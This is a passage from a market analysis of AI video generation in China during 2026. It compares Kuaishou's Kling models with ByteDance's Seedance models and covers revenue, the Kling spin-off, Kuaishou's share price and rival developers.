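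Story rights are harder to copy than production skills, so COL and iReader were better placed for lasting gains than companies that mainly make videos. A publisher can license the same novel for several adaptations, though it may earn less from each one if viewers have thousands of other dramas to watch. Much of the benefit could go to whoever controls the audience. Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, had 275 million monthly users in December 2025, nearly six times as many as its closest rival. ByteDance can therefore earn money from both the producers who use its model and the viewers who watch the results, but neither business was publicly traded.

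By September, falling earnings and layoffs at short-drama companies had confirmed some of the doubts about producers. COL was optimistic in April, when it wrote in the shareholder letter in its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), that the content industry's attitude to AI had gone from "panic" to "embrace" over the past year. It named Seedance 2.0 as an example of the new technology. At the time, COL was applying to list its shares in Hong Kong and described itself as an AI-driven entertainment platform.

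## Kling 3.0 and the competition in AI video

Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 on 5 February 2026, a week before ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0. Both models make clips of up to 15 seconds with sound and several shots. Kling gives users more precise control over each shot, while Seedance generally produces better movement and accepts more kinds of reference material. Kling's revenue rose quickly until March and then levelled off. By October both companies were selling newer models that make 30-second clips.

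### What Kling 3.0 offers

Kling 3.0 consists of two video models, Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni, and two image models. Omni has a storyboard feature that lets users set the length, shot size, viewpoint, action and camera movement of each shot, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). For a conversation between a man and a woman in a café, a user could ask for a six-second wide shot, a four-second close-up of the woman and five seconds of the man's reaction. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that users can also let the model plan the cuts.

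The model generates speech in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish, with various English accents and Chinese dialects. Several characters can talk in one clip, each in a different language, and the user controls their speaking order and delivery. Omni can copy a character's voice as well as appearance from a reference video. Kuaishou also advertises legible text, such as a logo that stays sharp on a moving shirt.

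The video resolution at launch is less clear, because Kuaishou's release mentions 2K and 4K only for images. *Kling API*, a guide from the reseller Apiframe, lists video modes of 720p, 1080p and 4K, and Sacra also gives a maximum of 4K. But Sacra's description dates from May or later, so Kuaishou may have added 4K video after the launch.

Kuaishou gave no price in the release and at first offered the model only to Ultra subscribers. Goldman Sachs found that Kling 3.0 cost more than Kuaishou's O1 and 2.6 Motion Control models but much less than foreign competitors, according to Wallstreetcn's *"KUAISHOU-W vs ByteDance" Who is stronger?* (2026). This comparison doesn't show whether Kling was cheaper than Seedance, whose prices Volcano Engine published only in March.

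### Choosing between the two models

The table combines Kuaishou's description with the test results for Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0.

| What the user needs | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts at exact times | Kling | It kept to the requested times better in independent tests |
| An exact opening picture, with movement copied from a video | Kling | It changes the picture less |
| A readable brand name | Probably Kling | Kuaishou advertises this, while ByteDance admits to inaccurate text |
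| Characters who speak different languages | Possibly Kling | Kuaishou offers control over each speaker, but no test has compared the two |
| Fast action or objects that collide | Seedance | Its movement and physics are better |
| The same faces after a cut | Seedance | It kept faces more consistent in most tests |
| Dissolves and fades | Seedance | Kling usually makes a plain cut instead |
| A style or visual effect copied from a reference | Seedance | Kling doesn't officially support either |

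Kling is the model to try first for a commercial that cuts to the beat of a song and shows the shop's name on the packaging. Seedance is the better choice for a sword fight in a short drama, unless the shots need exact lengths.

Kling also had a practical advantage abroad until late March, when CapCut began offering Seedance 2.0 outside China.

### How the two companies sell AI video

ByteDance can put its model inside apps that people already use. Someone editing a video in CapCut can generate a missing shot without opening another service, and Doubao users can try the model in the chatbot. This saves ByteDance much of the cost of finding customers, though many of them may never pay for a clip.

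Kuaishou has a large audience too, with 408 million daily users in late 2025, but Kling's revenue comes mainly from professional subscriptions and companies that use the API. Goldman Sachs wrote in February that Kling targeted businesses and professionals, especially abroad, while Seedance targeted consumers who wanted entertainment.

That distinction soon became less useful, as makers of short dramas and advertisements adopted Seedance. 杨宸 writes in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0* ("Kuaishou's Kling releases Kling 4.0") that by September, Seedance 2.5 had become the first choice of many creators. The DoNews column *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* (2026) ("Kling slows, an executive leaves, the parent makes a loss") puts Seedance's penetration of the short-drama industry at nearly 95%, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, Kling could have more than 5% of the market, because a studio can use both models.

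Kuaishou (2026) announced that Kling's revenue passed $20 million in December 2025. Kling contributed only 0.7% of Kuaishou's revenue that year, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou ramps up AI commercialization as Kling revenue hits $150 million* (2026).

| Period | Kling's revenue |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1.04 billion yuan |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 340 million yuan |
| First quarter of 2026 | 650 million yuan |
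| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 850 million yuan |
| Third quarter of 2026, brokers' forecast | About 850 million yuan |

The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from Euronext's *Alibaba, Tencent back Kuaishou's Kling AI* and Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the forecast comes from the DoNews column.

Growth seems to have stalled earlier than the quarterly totals suggest. In March, Kling was earning nearly $500 million a year, according to gmt8press' *Cheng Yixiao* (2026). The 850 million yuan for the second quarter also works out to about $500 million a year, so an average month that spring brought in little more than March had.

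ByteDance hasn't published a comparable figure for Seedance, though Volcano Engine's president said press reports of more than a billion yuan a month were too high. Kling averaged about 280 million yuan a month in the second quarter, so Seedance could have earned far less than reported and still have earned more than Kling.

### Separating Kling from Kuaishou

On 12 May, after press reports about a possible listing, Kuaishou confirmed in its *Voluntary Announcement* (2026) that it was considering restructuring the Kling business to raise outside money. Kling needed its own funding to compete with ByteDance for resources and staff, according to CnTechPost's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI in $2 billion funding round* (2026). Kuaishou had also promised the team share options tied to Kling's value at a future listing.

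Kuaishou lowered its target valuation for Kling from $20 billion to $18 billion, according to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China's Kling AI* (2026). In early July, investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu agreed to invest about $2.8 billion.

Bamboo Works' *Kuaishou's AI ace valued at 18 billion as countdown to spinoff begins* reports that outside investors would receive about 16.67% of Kling and Kuaishou's stake would fall to about 68.33%. The remaining 15% is presumably for the staff share plan. The DoNews column reports that the deal closed on 30 October and brought in about 19.8 billion yuan. Kling now has separate offices and management, but Kuaishou still controls it and includes its results in the group's accounts.

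### Kuaishou's share price

Kuaishou's Hong Kong-listed shares fell 2.7% on 9 February, the first trading day after the Seedance test began, although the Hang Seng index rose 1.8%, according to Dow Jones' *Kuaishou Technology Stock Falls 2.7% in Hong Kong* (2026). Investors who were buying Chinese publishers that day may have sold Kuaishou because it had a stronger competitor. But the shares had fallen on each of the six previous trading days, so Seedance didn't start the decline.

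| Date in 2026 | Price in Hong Kong dollars | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February, close | 69.30 | First trading day after the Seedance test began |
| 10 February, early high | 72.70 | Kuaishou had announced a partnership for the New Year television gala |
| 26 February, close | 63.60 | Third daily fall in a row |
| 26 March, close | 45.60 | Down 14% after Kuaishou announced its spending plans |
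| 20 November, close | 20.42 | Down 11.3% after Kuaishou reported a quarterly loss |

Stock News' *Kuaishou-W Rises Over 4% at Open Following CCTV Spring Festival Gala Partnership* (2026) linked the brief recovery on 10 February to both Kling 3.0 and the gala. The later prices come from Dow Jones' *Kuaishou Technology Stock Falls 4.1% in Hong Kong* (2026), Lv and Li's *China’s Kuaishou Slides as AI Spending Plans Overshadow Annual Profit Gain* (2026), and Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026).

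Kuaishou's shares lost about 71% between 9 February and 20 November, mostly for reasons other than Seedance. In the third quarter, its advertising revenue fell 11.1% and its live-streaming revenue fell 19%. ByteDance probably hurt Kuaishou more through Douyin than through Seedance. According to Nomura figures in the DoNews column, time spent on Douyin in August was up 25% from a year earlier, while time spent on Kuaishou was down 16%.

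By late September the stock market valued Kuaishou at about $17 billion, less than the $18 billion valuation of Kling alone. At that valuation, Kuaishou's 68% stake in Kling would be worth about $12 billion, leaving only $5 billion for its main business, an app with over 400 million daily users. Either investors placed a low value on the app, or they doubted that Kling was worth $18 billion.

### Room for more than one winner

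Goldman Sachs argued in February that several AI video companies could succeed at once. It expected the world market to grow from about $3 billion in 2025 to $29 billion in 2030, or roughly 57% a year, because advertisers and film-makers would use much more AI video. A company could then lose market share and still increase its sales.

Goldman's forecast of $280 million for Kling's 2026 revenue was cautious, since Kling earned about $220 million in the first half alone. Its advice to buy Kuaishou shares was much less successful. Stock News' *Goldman Sachs Reaffirms Buy Rating on Kuaishou, Citing Undervalued Kling AI* reported a twelve-month target of HK$87, more than four times the share price in late November.

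Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, made a similar case on 25 March. He said video generation was far from mature and that models like Seedance 2.0 enlarged the market by making it easier for ordinary people to create videos, according to Deep News' *Kuaishou's AI Video Platform Kling Aims to Double Revenue This Year* (2026). He also cited Seedance's use of several kinds of input as proof that Kuaishou had chosen the right direction with Kling O1 in December. Cheng was unlikely to tell investors that a competitor had overtaken Kuaishou, but his forecast that Kling's revenue would more than double in 2026 looks safe, since the first half already brought in 1.5 billion yuan, against 1.04 billion in all of 2025.

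Kuaishou planned to spend about 26 billion yuan on capital investment in 2026, up from 15 billion, according to Dolphin Research's *Kuaishou (Trans)* (2026). Much of the increase was for computers to train and run Kling and other models. ByteDance's annual capital spending plan is about 200 billion yuan, nearly eight times as much, according to the DoNews column, though that covers all of ByteDance's businesses.

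In November, Cheng acknowledged that "intensifying external competition" was hurting Kuaishou's business as a whole, according to ITBear科技资讯's transcript of the company's results call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reported that Kuaishou had done most of the year's capital spending by the end of June and planned to rent more of Kling's computing power from then on.

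### The other contenders and the end of Sora

Alibaba has two families of video models, Wan and HappyHorse. It also has a stake in Kling, and its cloud business led a 2 billion yuan funding round for ShengShu, the developer of Vidu, according to Reuters' *Chinese Startup Raises $293 Million to Tackle AGI with World Model* (2026). Alibaba can therefore profit from AI video even if customers choose Kling or Vidu over its own models. ShengShu plans to use the money for a "general world model", meant to simulate how people perceive and interact with their surroundings.

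Customers with suitable computers can download MiniMax's H3 model and run it themselves instead of paying for each clip. Yang Chen (杨宸) wrote that MiniMax and Alibaba were attracting users with good value for money.

Google is the strongest American competitor. Its newer Gemini Omni models overtook Veo 3.1 during the year, and one of them led Arena's text-to-video ranking in December.

OpenAI, by contrast, closed Sora. Deep News reported the decision on 25 March, about two years after OpenAI first presented the model, and by mid-June Bloomberg was calling it "now-defunct". Deep News saw the closure as a sign that such an expensive business is hard to sustain, but cited no explanation from OpenAI. Poor quality is a less likely reason, since Sora 2 Pro still followed prompts better than most competitors.

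Some of Sora's customers moved to Chinese services and at first helped Kling, according to 杨宸. They can't explain much of Kling's strong March, because news of Sora's closure came only in the last week of that month. Kling's revenue then did not rise much above its March level in the second quarter, so either the newcomers paid little or Kling lost other customers to Seedance and cheaper models at the same time.

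### Why Chinese companies do well in video

ByteDance and Kuaishou both run huge short-video platforms, which could supply footage for training. They also have years of experience in sorting videos and recognising their content, which helps with writing the descriptions that a model learns from. But neither company has disclosed how much of its users' footage it used to train these models. Data from short-video apps can't fully explain their success, because MiniMax and ShengShu built competitive models without a platform of that size, while Google owns YouTube and still spent much of the year behind ByteDance.

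Demand is better documented. In the last quarter of 2025, before Seedance 2.0 existed, advertisers spent 4 billion yuan running AI-generated ads on Kuaishou. Short dramas then added many more customers. The number of dramas active on Kuaishou each day grew by more than 350% between January and September, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Producers who make hundreds of clips a week quickly find a model's faults, and their payments help fund the next version. But cheap, capable models also helped create the boom in AI dramas, so demand explains the pace of improvement in 2026 better than it explains how Chinese companies caught up.

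Lighter copyright pressure in China may also have helped its developers. A Chinese court awarded only 10,000 yuan over AI pictures of Ultraman, far below the maximum an American court could award. Damages this low make it less risky to release a model first and add filters later. But Hollywood has accused American developers of similar conduct, and Chinese rules also require lawful training data. The advantage largely disappears abroad, where ByteDance had to delay its release and MiniMax faces a lawsuit from three studios.

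The most convincing explanation for China's strength in AI video seems to be demand from paying customers combined with competition among at least five capable Chinese developers. OpenAI's exit made China's position look even stronger. But Google's lead in December shows that Chinese developers don't have a secure hold on first place, despite their many good models.

### Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and the plan for Seedance 3.0

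ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, first on Jimeng, Doubao's paid version and other services. Kuaishou followed with Kling 4.0 on 15 October and began opening its API on 21 October, as 温 (2026) reported in *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线* ("Kling 4.0 API launches"). The table's details on Kling 4.0 come from 杨亮 (2026), *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* ("Kling 4.0 officially launches").

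| | Seedance 2.5 | Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip in one generation | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | Up to 30 | Up to 10 |
| Reference videos | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
| Reference sounds | Up to 10 audio clips | Voices, within a total of 15 references |
| Length with extensions | Several minutes | Up to 2 minutes |

Seedance 2.5 accepts far more material, which suits a scene with a large cast and many props. Kling 4.0 lets users set up to ten keyframes, images that the clip must match at chosen points. A user could draw a dancer's position every three seconds and have the model generate the movement in between. Kling now also accepts prompts of up to 8,000 tokens and can produce video with finer gradations of colour for professional editing.

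Each company also worked on something its competitor had done better. Kuaishou focused on fast action and large camera movements, where Seedance 2.0 had been ahead. ByteDance added editing by timestamp, which lets users change the picture or sound at a specific moment. Kuaishou also released Kling 4.0 Flash, a cheaper and faster version intended partly for short dramas, the market where Seedance is strongest.

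Early comparisons put Kling 4.0 roughly level with Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, according to *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Cheng said in November that customers' spending on Kling had risen since the launch, according to *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升* ("Kling 4.0 launch lifts Kling's billings") (罗, 2026), which gives no amount.

Kuaishou may not have long to benefit from its new model. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) cites a 30 November post by the film-maker Junie Lau saying that ByteDance plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December. The date is plausible, since it would be about five months after the release of version 2.5, which came out less than six months after version 2.0. But ByteDance hasn't confirmed the date or announced what the new model can do.
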